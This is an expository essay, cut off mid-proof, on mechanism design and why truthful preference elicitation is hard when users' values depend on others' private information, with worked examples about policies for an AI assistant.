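# Truthful preference elicitation for AI when users' values depend on others' information

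## Truthful reports and preferences that depend on what others know

Preference elicitation means finding out what people want so that a decision can take account of it. Developers of AI assistants do this often, by collecting ratings of answers, running surveys and votes, and sometimes consulting the public on the rules an assistant should follow. The results shape a system that many people share, so people may misreport their preferences to get the outcome they want. Their preferences may also depend on facts that only others know. For example, a user who would like franker answers about medicines might change her mind after hearing what the staff of a poison centre have seen. Economists in the field of mechanism design have studied both problems since the 1960s, mostly for auctions and public works. Most of their results for cases where both problems occur together are discouraging.

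People's stated preferences reach a language model by two main routes, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and constitutions. In RLHF, people compare answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those picks, and then adjust the assistant so that its answers score well on the reward model. A single comparison shifts the scores only slightly, but the scores affect how the assistant answers everybody. A constitution is a written list of principles used to train a model. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, published a new one in January 2026. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's intentions for Claude's values and behaviour. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reported that the company uses the text directly in training, to produce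 synthetic data and to rank the model's responses. Where a developer draws the principles from a public vote, each voter's answer can influence the text, and through it the rankings and the model.

### Mechanisms and signals

A mechanism is a rule that turns people's reports into a decision, and sometimes into payments. The economist Leonid Hurwicz introduced the idea in 1960. In his version, participants send messages, and a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *Mechanism Design Theory*, 2007). Examples include a ballot together with its counting rule, an auction, and a procedure that turns ratings into a reward model.

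A person's signal, or type, is her private information that bears on the decision. When companies bid for the right to drill for oil, one company's signal might be the result of a seismic test it paid for. A signal need not be a single number. McLean and Postlewaite (2013), in *Implementation with Interdependent Valuations*, give the case of a bidder who knows something about the quantity of oil in a field, its chemistry, the capacity of her refinery and the demand in her market. Economists call a decision efficient if it has the largest total value across people, given all the signals. Because different people hold the signals, whoever runs the mechanism can be sure of an efficient decision only by getting them to reveal what they know.

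The revelation principle, a result from the 1970s, simplifies the search for such mechanisms. Suppose that in the equilibrium of some procedure (when nobody gains by changing strategy alone), a person with signal *t* sends the message *m(t)*. We can replace this procedure with a direct one, in which she reports *t* and the organiser sends *m(t)* for her. If she could gain by reporting a false signal *t′*, she could also have gained by sending *m(t′)* in the original procedure, which would then not have been in equilibrium. So a direct procedure with honest reports can achieve anything that a more complicated one achieves in equilibrium. This is mostly bad news for anyone designing a consultation, because if no direct mechanism can do a job with honest reports, no ballot, rating scale or bargaining round can do it in equilibrium either. However, Conitzer and Walsh point out in *Barriers to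 Manipulation in Voting* that the argument assumes people can always compute their best strategy, and that when they cannot, an untruthful mechanism sometimes does better than any truthful one.

### Private, common and interdependent values

The simplest assumption, called private values, is that each person's preferences depend only on her own signal. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2020) gives the example of a charity auction for dinner with a celebrity, where the dinner's value to one bidder does not depend on its value to the others.

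With oil leases, by contrast, the amount of oil underground is the same whoever drills, so a company that saw a rival's test results would revise its own estimate. In 1969 the economist Robert Wilson analysed the extreme case, in which a lease is worth the same to every bidder and bidders differ only in what they know about its value. Bidders in this case have common values, meaning that they would agree on the lease's worth if they pooled all their signals.

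Most real cases lie between the two. A house buyer cares about the result of an inspection that another buyer commissioned, and also about whether she likes the garden. Eden, Feldman and colleagues (2019), in *Combinatorial Auctions with Interdependent Valuations*, give a typical formula for such cases: a person's value is her own signal plus some fraction β of the sum of everyone else's. Values are then interdependent, and people may still disagree after they have pooled everything they know. (Usage varies. Many economists count common values as a kind of interdependence, and McLean and Postlewaite stretch "common value" to cover people who value the same facts differently.)

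A small example will carry most of the argument. It comes from Feng, Niemeyer and Wu (2023), in *The limits of ex post implementation without transfers*, who write of a safe and a risky option; here the options are two policies for a shared AI assistant. Two users must settle on how freely it answers questions about medicines. The Cautious policy is worth 0 to both. The Permissive policy is worth θi + βθj to user *i*, where θi is her own signal about benefit and harm, θj is the other user's, each signal lies between −1 and 1, and β lies between 0 and 1. User 1 nurses a sick relative and has seen how useful frank answers are, so θ1 = 0.5. User 2 works at a poison centre and has seen the damage, so θ2 = −0.6. How much each gains or loses from the Permissive policy depends on β:

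| β | Kind of values | Worth to user 1 | Worth to user 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Private | 0.5 | −0.6 |
| 1/2 | Interdependent | 0.2 | −0.35 |
| 1 | Common | −0.1 | −0.1 |

At β = 0 the users want different things, and sharing information would not change that. At β = 1 they agree once they know both signals. User 1, going by her own experience, would probably have asked for the Permissive policy, which would have been the wrong choice by her own values. The middle row mixes the two situations. User 2's information cuts the Permissive policy's value to user 1 by more than half, yet she still prefers it, so she has something to learn from user 2 and also a reason to exaggerate. Had her own signal been 0.2, the Permissive policy would have been worth 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 to her at β = 1/2, and learning user 2's signal would have changed her vote.

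The total value of the Permissive policy is (1 + β)(θ1 + θ2). This is negative in every row, so the Cautious policy is efficient in all of them. To choose the efficient policy, a developer needs to know only whether the two signals add up to more than zero.

Economists call it an informational externality when one person's signal changes how much another values an outcome. This differs from an allocative externality, where a person cares about what others receive, whatever anyone knows. *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 1999) discusses patent licences, which can involve both. A firm that wins a licence to a new technique earns less if its competitor wins one too, which is an allocative externality. How much less depends on how the technique would change the competitor's costs, which only the competitor knows, so there is also an informational externality.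 Similarly, a parent who objects to an AI assistant giving strangers' teenagers frank answers about drugs may have a purely allocative concern. If her objection would fade once she learned how teenagers use the answers, part of it was informational.

### Honesty when values are private

The strictest standard of honesty is strategyproofness, which requires that honest reporting be best for each person whatever the others report. The second-price auction meets this standard under private values. Bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2020) explains that a bidder who bids below her true value does not lower the price she would pay and only risks losing an object she would have gained from. If she bids above her value, all she does is risk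 winning at a loss.

The economists William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves extended this reasoning to group decisions in general, in what is now called the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism. For a yes-or-no project, each person reports what it is worth to her, and the project goes ahead if the reports add up to more than its cost. If it does, each person pays the cost minus everyone else's reported total. In the example at β = 0, the Permissive policy costs nothing, so if it wins, each user receives the other's reported value, or pays it if it is negative. Honest reports of 0.5 and −0.6 add up to −0.1, so the Cautious policy wins and both users end with 0. If user 1 inflates her report to 0.7, the Permissive policy wins, but she gains 0.5 from it and pays 0.6, which leaves her 0.1 worse off than telling the truth. Because the payment makes her bear the harm to user 2, she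 wants the Permissive policy exactly when its total value to both users is positive.

The result holds for any number of options and for signals of any dimension, provided that an extra unit of money is worth the same to people however much they have. Its best-known defect is that the payments do not balance. With signals of 0.5 and 0.3, the Permissive policy wins and an outsider has to pay the two users a total of 0.8. In other versions the organiser collects a surplus, and returning it to the participants would weaken their incentive to report honestly. The standard payments also guarantee honest reports only when values are private, meaning that what a policy is worth to one user does not depend on the other's signal.

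Votes and ratings normally come without payments of this kind, and much less is possible without them, even under private values. Conitzer and Walsh give a small example in which three people vote among options *a*, *b* and *c*. The option with the most first-place votes wins, and ties go to the earlier letter. Voter 1 names *a*, voter 2 names *b*, and voter 3 likes *c* best, then *b*, then *a*. If voter 3 votes honestly, all three options tie and *a* wins, which is her worst result. She gets a better result by naming *b*, because *b* then wins.

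Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that changing the counting rule does not solve this problem. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies to any rule that always picks one winner from three or more options and lets people rank them in any order. Under such a rule, either one fixed voter always gets her way, some option can never win, or someone can sometimes gain by misreporting. *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (Gibbard, 1973) covers systems in which chance plays no role. Gibbard later showed that lotteries help only a little, because a strategyproof random rule has to be a mixture of rules that depend on at most one voter's report and rules under which at most two options can win.

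The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem does not apply to every vote. Suppose the options lie along a line, say from the most guarded to the frankest medical answers, and each person likes a setting less the further it lies from her favourite on either side. Then choosing the median favourite is strategyproof, because a voter on one side of the median cannot move it towards herself by exaggerating. But nobody can make people's preferences take that shape. The theorem also does not cover choices between two options, where majority voting is strategyproof under private values. The running example has only two policies partly for this reason, so that the theorem cannot explain any failure of honesty there.

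Conitzer and Walsh observe that strategic misreporting favours well-informed voters over the rest, and that an option most people like can lose because everyone expects it to. Afterwards nobody knows how popular that option was. This loss of information may be the most serious problem for a developer who treats the reports as data about what users want.

### Honesty on average

One response is to lower the standard. A mechanism is Bayesian truthful if honest reporting is best on average, given a person's beliefs about the others' signals and provided the others report honestly. The three-person vote meets this standard for some beliefs. Suppose voter 3 thinks each of the others is equally likely to name any of the three options, so that all nine pairs of votes are equally likely. If she names *c*, then *c* wins in five of them, *b* in one and *a* in three. If she names *b*, then *b* wins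 in five, *c* in one and *a* in three. Naming *a* only makes *a* more likely to win. Since she prefers *c* to *b*, she should vote honestly; she had a reason to name *b* only when she knew how the others would vote. A similar count holds for any other ranking.

Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet showed in 1979 that, under private values, payments that meet the weaker standard of Bayesian truthfulness can also be both efficient and balanced, which VCG payments in general cannot. But some people would rather stay out once they know their own signal, so the scheme works only where taking part is compulsory.

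This argument for honesty depends on what the voter believes. If she has seen an opinion poll, she no longer thinks all nine pairs equally likely, and the argument may fail. Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues (2006), in *The Limits of ex post Implementation*, give this sensitivity as the reason to look for more robust standards. McLean and Postlewaite add that people have a motive to spy on each other if knowing the others' signals would show them when to lie. Feng and colleagues make the more practical point that institutions use one procedure for many decisions, each with a different distribution of information. The same is true of a rating system that handles both recipes and medical questions, and its designer can hardly know what every rater believes about every other.

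### Why interdependence calls for another standard

Strategyproofness does not depend on beliefs, but it is too demanding a standard under interdependent values, even when users' interests are aligned. Let β = 1 in the example, so that the users want the same thing once they know both signals, and let the rule choose the Permissive policy when the two reports add up to more than zero. If both users are honest, this rule always gives them what they want. Now suppose that user 2, through carelessness or for some motive of his own, reports −0.3 instead of −0.6. User 1 honestly reports 0.5, so the sum is 0.2 and the rule chooses the Permissive policy, although it is really worth −0.1 to her. Because user 2's report was false, she would have done better to report 0.2, which would have lowered the sum to −0.1 and led the rule to choose the Cautious policy.

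This cannot happen under private values. At β = 0 the Permissive policy is worth 0.5 to user 1 whatever user 2 says, so his false report may change the decision but cannot mislead her about what she wants. When values are interdependent, the rule also uses his report as evidence about her interests. *Fair Division with Interdependent Values* (2023) notes that when one person misreports, another may not even know her own true valuation. Eden and colleagues describe an auction in which a bidder reports truthfully and wins, but pays more than the object is worth to her because the price was calculated using a rival's false signal. According to Jehiel and Moldovanu, Steven Williams and Roy Radner had shown by 1988 that efficient strategyproof mechanisms do not in general exist in such settings, even with payments.

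Economists therefore turned to a standard between the other two. A mechanism is ex post truthful if honest reporting is best for each person whatever the others' signals are, provided the others report honestly. The adding-up rule at β = 1 meets this standard. If user 2 tells the truth, user 1 can do no better than tell the truth herself, whether his signal is −0.6 or 0.9, and she would not regret it after seeing his signal. Because this holds whatever users believe about each other's signals, they have no motive to spy on each other. *Interdependent Values without Single-Crossing* (2018) treats this as the strongest standard available when values are interdependent, and *Complexity of Auctions with Interdependence* (2026) uses "truthful" on its own to mean ex post truthful.

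Every strategyproof mechanism is ex post truthful, and every ex post truthful mechanism is Bayesian truthful, whatever people believe. Under private values, strategyproofness and ex post truthfulness are equivalent. If user 1's preferences do not depend on what user 2 knows, then user 2 affects her only through his report. Any report he could make would be honest for some signal, so if honesty is best for her against every honest report, it is best against every report. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which concerns strategyproof rules, therefore also limits ex post truthful rules when values are private.

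The condition "provided the others report honestly" is more demanding than it may seem. Chung and Ely (2019), in *Efficient and Dominance Solvable Auctions with Interdependent Valuations*, warn that the standard depends on considerable coordination among the participants. The auctions they study, which extend VCG payments to interdependent values, have many other equilibria that are just as stable, most of them inefficient, and nothing in the standard leads people to the honest one. Two bidders who know each other might manage to coordinate, but thousands of strangers rating an assistant's answers have less reason to trust one another's reports, and a few careless or hostile raters are enough to break the condition. Even this weakened standard is hard to meet. Feng and colleagues prove that without payments, a rule that uses no lottery can satisfy it in the running example at any β strictly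 between 0 and 1 only by ignoring what the users report.

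## Why payments fail when people hold several kinds of information

With payments, a developer can make honest reporting each user's best choice in the running example and still choose the efficient policy, but the VCG payments must be changed first. Suppose β = 1/2, θ1 = 0.5 and θ2 = −0.6. The Permissive policy is worth 0.2 to user 1 and −0.35 to user 2, so the Cautious policy is efficient. Under VCG, the developer chooses the Permissive policy if the two reports add up to more than zero, and then pays each user what the policy is worth to the other, as calculated from the reports. A negative payment is a charge. If both users are honest, the developer chooses the Cautious policy and nobody pays. If user 1 instead reports 1, the reports add up to 0.4, so the developer chooses the Permissive policy, whose calculated value to user 2 is −0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = −0.1. User 1 pays 0.1 for a policy that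 is worth 0.2 to her, so she gains 0.1 by exaggerating.

Under private values her report would have affected only the decision and not the size of her bill. Here the developer also uses it to work out how much the policy harms user 2, and the more she exaggerates, the smaller the harm looks. (A timid lie would not pay. If she reported 0.7, her bill would be 0.25, which is more than the policy is worth to her.)

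### The repair when each person has one signal

The remedy is to calculate user 1's payment at the signal where the decision switches instead of the one she reports. Since user 2 reported −0.6, the Permissive policy wins once user 1's report passes 0.6. At that point the policy is worth −0.6 + 0.3 = −0.3 to user 2, so user 1 pays 0.3 if the policy wins, whether she reported 0.61 or 1. This is more than the 0.2 the policy is worth to her, so she no longer wants to exaggerate.

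In general, the outcome switches when user *i* reports −θj. At that report, the Permissive policy is worth θj − βθj = (1 − β)θj to user *j*. If user *i* receives this amount when the Permissive policy wins, her total gain is θi + βθj + (1 − β)θj = θi + θj. This is positive exactly when the Permissive policy is efficient, so she can do no better than report honestly if user *j* does too. The formula gives the ordinary VCG payment at β = 0 and zero at β = 1, as expected when both users want the same thing.

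Jehiel and Moldovanu prove a version for any number of people and options. As one person's signal rises while everyone else's reports stay fixed, the efficient option changes at certain switching signals. At each of these, the payment she receives changes by the amount that the switch adds to the others' total value. Both options have the same total value across everyone at that signal, so she loses what the others gain from the switch, and the payment leaves her indifferent. Above the switching signal she prefers the new option, as long as her value for it grows faster with her signal than her value for the old one. The payments do not depend on how likely the signals are, and the mechanism is ex post truthful.

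This construction needs a condition called single-crossing, which requires two rankings of the options to agree. One ranks them by how much a rise in a person's signal adds to her own value for each option, and the other by how much it adds to the total value. The rankings agree in the running example, where a rise of 0.1 in θi adds 0.1 to user *i*'s value for the Permissive policy and 0.1 × (1 + β) to the total, while the value of the Cautious policy stays at zero. The name comes from auctions. Chung and Ely require that as a bidder's signal rises, the difference between her value and a rival's crosses zero at most once, from negative to positive.

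The condition can fail. Suppose that user 1 sells food supplements, and her signal measures how easily frank answers steer people towards her products. The Permissive policy is worth θ1 to her and θ2 − 2θ1 to user 2, for a total of θ2 − θ1. If θ2 = 0.3, the policy is efficient when θ1 = 0.1 but not when θ1 = 0.5, yet she values it more when θ1 = 0.5. Any bill low enough for her to accept the policy at 0.1 is also low enough at 0.5, so no payments can bring about the efficient choice.

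*Ex-post implementation with interdependent values* (Goyal and Narayanan, 2021) shows which rules payments can make ex post truthful in auctions of a single object. If a bidder's value rises with her own signal, at a rate that never falls, a rule qualifies if and only if a higher signal never lowers her chance of winning. Single-crossing matters because it gives the efficient rule this property.

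Single-crossing is a fairly mild requirement. It consists of inequalities, so if they hold by some margin, they still hold after small changes in how people's values depend on each other's signals. A harder requirement may be that the developer must know β to calculate (1 − β)θj. The economists Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin designed auctions that avoid the need to know β, but bidders must submit bids contingent on the other bidders' values. Like ordinary VCG payments, the repaired payments do not balance.

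### Maskin's example

So far, one number has represented everything a person knows. Maskin showed in 1992 that efficiency can be impossible to achieve when one number is not enough, and Jehiel and Moldovanu restate his example with two people and two outcomes. The example applies to a developer who can add only one of two tools to an assistant. User 1 wants tool A, which is for people who care for a sick relative, and user 2 wants tool B, which is for the staff of poison centres. Neither has any use for the other's tool.

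Each user has two signals. The first (s11 for user 1, s21 for user 2) is how much time the tool would save that user. The second (s12 and s22) is evidence about how well the assistant knows medicines, which matters equally for both tools. Tool A is worth s11 + s12 + s22 to user 1, and tool B is worth s21 + s12 + s22 to user 2. Let user 2's signals be 0.5 and 0.1, and compare two possibilities for user 1:

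| User 1's signals | Worth of A to user 1 | Worth of B to user 2 | Efficient tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.2) | 0.9 | 0.8 | A |
| (0.2, 0.6) | 0.9 | 1.2 | B |

In both rows user 1's signals add up to 0.8, and only this sum matters to her. She values tool A at 0.9 either way, so she ranks all combinations of tool and payment in the same order. Any report that is best for her with signals (0.6, 0.2) is also best with (0.2, 0.6), so no payment can give her a reason to tell the developer which pair she has. But the efficient choice depends on which pair she has. The evidence about medicines adds the same amount to the value of both tools, so tool A is efficient exactly when s11 is larger than s21.

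A user who is indifferent between two reports might choose the honest one out of goodwill, but a small change in the sum of her signals would end that indifference. Suppose she is indifferent between a report that leads to tool A and one that leads to tool B when her signals add up to 0.8. If they added up to 0.81, she would strictly prefer the report that leads to A, however the 0.81 was divided between the signals. So goodwill can help only at exceptional values of the sum, but the developer needs honest reports at every value.

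Packing both signals into one number, for instance by writing (0.6, 0.2) as 0.62, does not help either, because the repair relied on values that rise with the signal. Bikhchandani (2006), in *Ex post implementation in environments with private goods*, notes that one can always pack signals without losing information, but that values then no longer rise steadily with the packed signal. In the tool example, user 1 values tool A at 0.9 when her packed signal is 0.62 and at only 0.8 when it is 0.70.

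The example holds even when interdependence is weak. Suppose that evidence about medicines counts fully for the user who holds it, but only a fraction *b* as much for the other user. Jehiel and Moldovanu show that exact efficiency remains impossible for any nonzero *b*, however small.

Jehiel and Moldovanu also prove a general result that explains the example. No efficient mechanism is truthful, even in the Bayesian sense, if someone with a stake in an option also holds separate information that affects only other people's value for it, and the efficient decision depends on that information. User 1's information fits this description when it is written as (s11 + s12, s12) instead of (s11, s12), because the first number then covers everything that affects her own value and the second affects only user 2's. The stake causes the problem, since a toxicologist who would like to have tool A has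 a reason to mislead the developer about how well the assistant knows medicines, while one who will never use either tool has none.

### When private and social trade-offs differ

In Maskin's example, user 1 had two signals but cared only about the value of tool A. Jehiel and Moldovanu concede in their 2005 survey, *Allocative and Informational Externalities in Auctions and Related Mechanisms*, that this failure is not very surprising, because a person's choices can hardly reveal more dimensions of information than there are outcomes she cares about. This explanation does not apply to the main theorem of their 2001 paper, which covers people who have a separate signal for each option and care about every option.

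Suppose the developer must choose between frank medical answers and a link to a human pharmacist. User 1 has evidence *f* about frank answers and evidence *p* about the link, and the two options are worth *f* and *p* to her. Her evidence about frank answers matters just as much to user 2, but her evidence about the link concerns only opening hours in her own region, so it doesn't affect the link's value to him. User 2's own signals matter only to him, and they add 0.1 to the value of frank answers and 0.7 to the value of the link. The total value to both users is therefore 2*f* + 0.1 for frank answers and *p* + 0.7 for the link.

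If user 1's signals are *f* = 0.6 and *p* = 0.4, frank answers are efficient, with a total value of 1.3 against 1.1 for the link. If they are *f* = 0.3 and *p* = 0.1, the link is efficient, with a total value of 0.8 against 0.7 for frank answers. But user 1 prefers frank answers by 0.2 in both cases, so her incentives are the same and the developer cannot tell the cases apart. This happens because one unit of evidence for frank answers offsets one unit for the link in her own value, but two units in the total value.

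Jehiel and Moldovanu call these the private and social rates of information substitution. Write *a(k)* for the weight that a person's signal about option *k* has in her own value for it, and *A(k)* for its weight in the total value. According to their theorem, an efficient mechanism can be Bayesian truthful only if

*a(k)/a(l) = A(k)/A(l)*

for each person and for any two options *k* and *l* that, as far as she can tell from her own signals, might both turn out to be efficient. In the example, the left-hand side is 1 and the right-hand side is 2.

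The proof looks at how a person's expected payoff changes with her signals. Let *q(k)* be the probability, given her signals, that the mechanism chooses option *k* when everyone is honest. If her signal about *k*, written *s(k)*, rises a little, her expected payoff rises at the rate *a(k)q(k)*, because the option is now worth more to her and she gets it with probability *q(k)*. (Adjusting her report makes no difference to first order, since honesty was already best.) Now let her signals about *k* and *l* both rise, one after the other. The total change in her payoff cannot depend on which rises first. Jehiel and Moldovanu compare this to climbing a mountain, where the height gained is the same by every path. In terms of calculus, the cross-derivatives of the payoff must be equal:

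*a(k) ∂q(k)/∂s(l) = a(l) ∂q(l)/∂s(k)*

Efficiency imposes an equation of the same form, which the Jehiel and Moldovanu survey derives with a short argument. People who cared only about the total value would report honestly to an efficient mechanism without any payments, so the probabilities it produces must satisfy the same equation with *A* in place of *a*. Dividing one equation by the other gives the theorem.

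The rates match under private values, where *A(k)* equals *a(k)*, and when every signal matters equally to everybody. They also match if a signal always counts for other people at the same fraction β of what it counts for its holder, provided β is the same for every option. If β is 0.5 for frank answers and 0.51 for the pharmacist link, the condition fails. Weights picked at random would satisfy it with probability zero. The condition is much stricter than single-crossing because it requires equalities rather than just inequalities.

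The one exception, which a developer could try to bring about, is a large decision that splits into independent small ones, with each signal bearing on only one of them. The repaired payments can then settle the small decisions one at a time. The survey's example is two objects whose values add up, which the seller can auction separately. A developer might likewise settle the assistant's medical frankness and its sense of humour separately, provided that the value of one does not depend on the other. Frank answers and a pharmacist link are unlikely to be independent, since someone who has the link needs frank answers less.

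The theorem's two main assumptions are that utility is linear in money and that people's signals are statistically independent, so user 1 can infer nothing about user 2's signal from her own. Jehiel and Moldovanu call independence their most seriously restrictive assumption, and it poorly describes users who have read the same news. Correlated signals can make efficiency possible again, though sometimes only with enormous payments. However, this does not help a developer who wants honesty to be each user's best strategy whatever users believe about each other, because the mechanism would also have to work for users who believe the signals are independent, and no efficient mechanism exists for them.

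The theorem otherwise assumes very little. It applies as soon as one person has two signals, and it holds even if payments do not have to balance, the organiser has unlimited money, and people can be compelled to take part.

### Rules that are less than efficient

A developer might give up efficiency and ask only for a rule that takes some account of what users report. In 2006 Jehiel and colleagues showed that this too is usually impossible by the ex post standard. Their theorem covers deterministic rules, which use no lottery, when at least two people have signals of two or more dimensions. For generic valuations, payments can make such a rule ex post truthful only if it selects the same option whatever anybody reports.

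In an ex post truthful mechanism, user 1's payment may depend on the option chosen and on user 2's signals. Her own report can affect the payment only by changing the option, because otherwise she could choose her report to get the same option at a better price. User 2's signals therefore set a price list for user 1, and her signals set one for him. The mechanism works only if both users, given their price lists, always want the same option. This requires them to switch from one option to the other at exactly the same combinations of signals. Otherwise, they would want different options at some nearby combinations.

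When each user has one signal, the price lists can often be set so that both users switch between outcomes at the same points. When each has two, a further condition must hold at every such point: the rate at which user 1's first signal offsets her second must be the same for her as for user 2, after accounting for his price list. That price list depends only on user 1's signals, so the same adjustment must work whatever signals user 2 has. In general, his signals change the two rates differently, and no price list can keep them equal.

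In an example from Jehiel and Moldovanu's survey, two users each have one signal about each of two options, *k* and *l*. A user's value for *k* is her own signal about it multiplied by a + bθ, where θ is the other user's signal about *k*, and similarly for *l*. The coefficients *a* and *b* can differ by user and option. A rule that is not constant can be ex post truthful only if the ratio of *b* for *k* to *b* for *l* is the same for both users. If user 1's *b* is 0.2 for *k* and 0.4 for *l*, and user 2's is 0.3 for *k*, then user 2's must be exactly 0.6 for *l*, and even at 0.61 only constant rules can be ex post truthful.

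A statement holds generically if the exceptions form a negligible set, as a line does within a plane. In the example, the coefficients that satisfy the equation take up no volume in the eight-dimensional space of all possible coefficients. Jehiel and colleagues prove the corresponding statement for the much larger space of all valuation functions.

Exceptions to a generic result can still be common in practice, because people's values aren't drawn at random. Some of the most natural models are exceptions, including Maskin's example. Each user's signals add a fixed amount to her own value, whatever the other user knows, and the survey shows that a modified VCG mechanism works for such values. The developer compares the sums of the users' own signals, 0.8 for user 1 and 0.6 for user 2, and builds tool A. User 1 pays 0.7 for it, which is user 2's sum plus the 0.1 that his evidence adds to her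 value. The tool is worth 0.9 to her, so she gains 0.2. This gain equals the difference between the two sums, so she has no reason to misreport hers.

This rule is ex post truthful and responds to reports, but it ignores what each user's evidence means for the other. It selects tool A in both rows of the table, which is right in the first row but loses 0.3 in value in the second. If signals lie between 0 and 1 and evidence about medicines counts for the other user at a fraction *b*, the loss compared with the best choice is never more than *b*. The loss is therefore small when the interdependence is weak, even though exact efficiency is impossible.

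Rules of this type are also the only ones left under private values if people may have any values for three or more options. Kevin Roberts proved in 1979 that payments can then make a deterministic rule strategyproof only if it maximises a weighted sum of people's values, possibly with a fixed bonus for each option. A developer could give some users more weight or favour the cautious option, but could do little else. This still leaves much more choice than generic interdependent values do, since only constant rules remain in that case.

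The 2006 theorem has other limits. If only one person has several signals, some rules that respond to reports are ex post truthful for a wide range of preferences, although efficiency is impossible even then. A weaker standard can also avoid the generic impossibility, as *Posterior Implementation versus Ex-Post Implementation* (Jehiel, Meyer-Ter-Vehn and colleagues, 2007) shows by example. This standard requires only that a person's strategy be best given the information the mechanism discloses, rather than given everything that others know.

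### Caring about what others receive

Whether the 2006 theorem applies depends partly on allocative externalities. These cause problems in ordinary auctions even when no bidder has private information. Suppose three firms bid in a second-price auction for a patent worth 10 to each. Firms 1 and 2 are close rivals, and each loses 6 if the other wins but only 2 if firm 3 wins. Firm 3 loses 4 if either of them wins.

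If firms 1 and 2 expect to compete with each other, both bid 16, and one of them wins at that price. If they expect firm 3 to win, they bid only 12, and firm 3, which would pay up to 14, gets the patent for 12. Jehiel and Moldovanu, whose survey gives this example with letters instead of numbers, conclude that a firm's value for the patent is not well defined until we know who would win it otherwise. Firms may also gain by staying out of the auction. If two established firms both want to keep a newcomer out, each would rather the other paid to outbid it.

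Under private values, the VCG mechanism can handle allocative externalities because it asks people what each complete outcome is worth to them, including who gets what. A parent who dislikes what an assistant tells other people's children can report a negative value for that policy, and the usual payments give her no reason to lie. Difficulties arise when allocative and informational externalities occur together, because each person then cares about many more outcomes and has more kinds of information that matter to others. Allocative externalities also tend to give at least two people a stake in every choice between two outcomes, a condition on which the 2006 theorem depends.

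Bikhchandani shows that a rule can avoid this problem when buyers care only about what they themselves receive. With one object and two buyers, there are three outcomes: buyer 1 gets the object, buyer 2 gets it, or the seller keeps it. Buyer 1 does not mind which of the last two happens. Only buyer 2 has a stake in that choice, so nobody else's trade-offs have to match his. The rule can therefore have the seller keep the object whenever the decision between the buyers is close.

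In Bikhchandani's example, each buyer has two signals between 0 and 1, *p* and *c*. The object's value to him is his *p* plus the product of the two buyers' *c*'s. The seller offers it to each buyer at a price equal to the other buyer's *p* + *c*. Suppose buyer 1's signals are (0.8, 0.5) and buyer 2's are (0.3, 0.4). The object is worth 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0 to buyer 1, who faces a price of 0.7 and buys. It is worth 0.5 to buyer 2, who faces a price of 1.3 and does not buy. The two buyers never both want to buy. Neither can influence his own price, so each does best by being honest if the other is honest, even though both have two-dimensional signals and interdependent values.

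Under this rule, the seller often keeps the object. If buyer 1's signals are (0.4, 0.5) instead, the object is worth 0.6 to him and 0.5 to buyer 2, but the prices are 0.7 and 0.9, so nobody buys. When all four signals are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the object goes unsold about 39% of the time. Bikhchandani gives an alternative in which each buyer's price is the other's *p* plus the square of the other's *c*. It leaves the object unsold only about 12% of the time, but it sometimes sells to the buyer who values it less.

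Bikhchandani concludes that informational externalities lead to the generic impossibility only when combined with public goods or with consumers who care about what others consume. A policy for a shared assistant is a public good in this sense, because it applies to everyone. Changing the policy normally affects many users at once, and there is no equivalent of withholding an object from one person while leaving the rest unaffected. A developer could come closer to Bikhchandani's case of private goods by letting each user adjust her own assistant. That would work for tone or length, where few people mind what others choose, but not for a parent who is concerned about what the assistant tells other people's teenagers.

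## Why truthful group decisions without payments are rarer still

A company that consults the public about its assistant's rules does not charge the people whose side wins. It may pay them for taking part, but the fee doesn't depend on what they say, so it cannot correct their incentives. User 1 in the running example therefore cares only about which policy wins. If the Permissive policy is worth more than 0 to her, she will report whatever makes it win, whether it is worth 0.01 or 0.9. With payments, a developer could at least get honest reports from people who hold one signal each. Feng and colleagues show that without payments, a developer cannot get honest reports even from these people, unless values are purely private or purely common.

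### Honesty under every belief

Their theorem uses the ex post standard, which requires honesty to be best at every combination of signals. Bergemann and Morris (2005) give the main argument for this strict standard in *Robust mechanism design*. Suppose a developer wants a rule that makes honesty best on average for each user, whatever users believe about each other's signals. User 1 might have talked to user 2 and be certain that θ2 = −0.6, in which case honesty is best on average for her only if it is best at θ2 = −0.6. She could equally have been certain of any other value, so honesty has to be best at every value, which is the ex post standard. Conversely, every ex post truthful rule is also Bayesian truthful, whatever users believe.

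Bergemann and Morris prove the equivalence for any procedure, including those that ask people about their beliefs as well as their signals. It holds when the developer has chosen one outcome for each combination of signals, but it can fail when several outcomes would be acceptable, because the choice among them may then depend on people's beliefs.

Seven years later, Bergemann and Morris (2012), in *An Introduction into Robust Mechanism Design*, traced the concern back to Robert Wilson, the economist who had analysed oil leases. Wilson complained in 1987 that game theorists assumed too much about what participants know of each other. Mechanisms that were optimal in theory often depended on details that no designer would have. This is a fair worry about a consultation that anyone can join. But "every belief" includes some very odd ones, and a developer willing to rule those out can require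 less of the mechanism.

### Two users and four regions

Let β = 1/2, so that the Permissive policy is worth θ1 + θ2/2 to user 1 and θ2 + θ1/2 to user 2. Suppose the developer chooses this policy only if the two reports imply that both users prefer it. If θ1 = −0.3 and θ2 = 0.3, the policy is worth −0.15 to user 1 and 0.15 to user 2, so with truthful reports the developer chooses the Cautious policy. But if user 2 reports 0.7, the Permissive policy appears to be worth −0.3 + 0.35 = 0.05 to user 1, and the developer chooses it. User 2 gains 0.15 by misleading the developer into thinking that user 1 prefers the Permissive policy.

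Every rule that responds to the reports has a flaw of this kind. To see why, draw the possible signals as a square, with θ1 running across and θ2 running up. User 1 is indifferent between the policies along the steep line θ1 = −θ2/2, and user 2 along the shallow line θ2 = −θ1/2. The lines cross at the centre and cut the square into four regions. In one region both users prefer the Permissive policy, in the opposite one both prefer the Cautious policy, and in the other two they disagree. Five points are enough for the proof:

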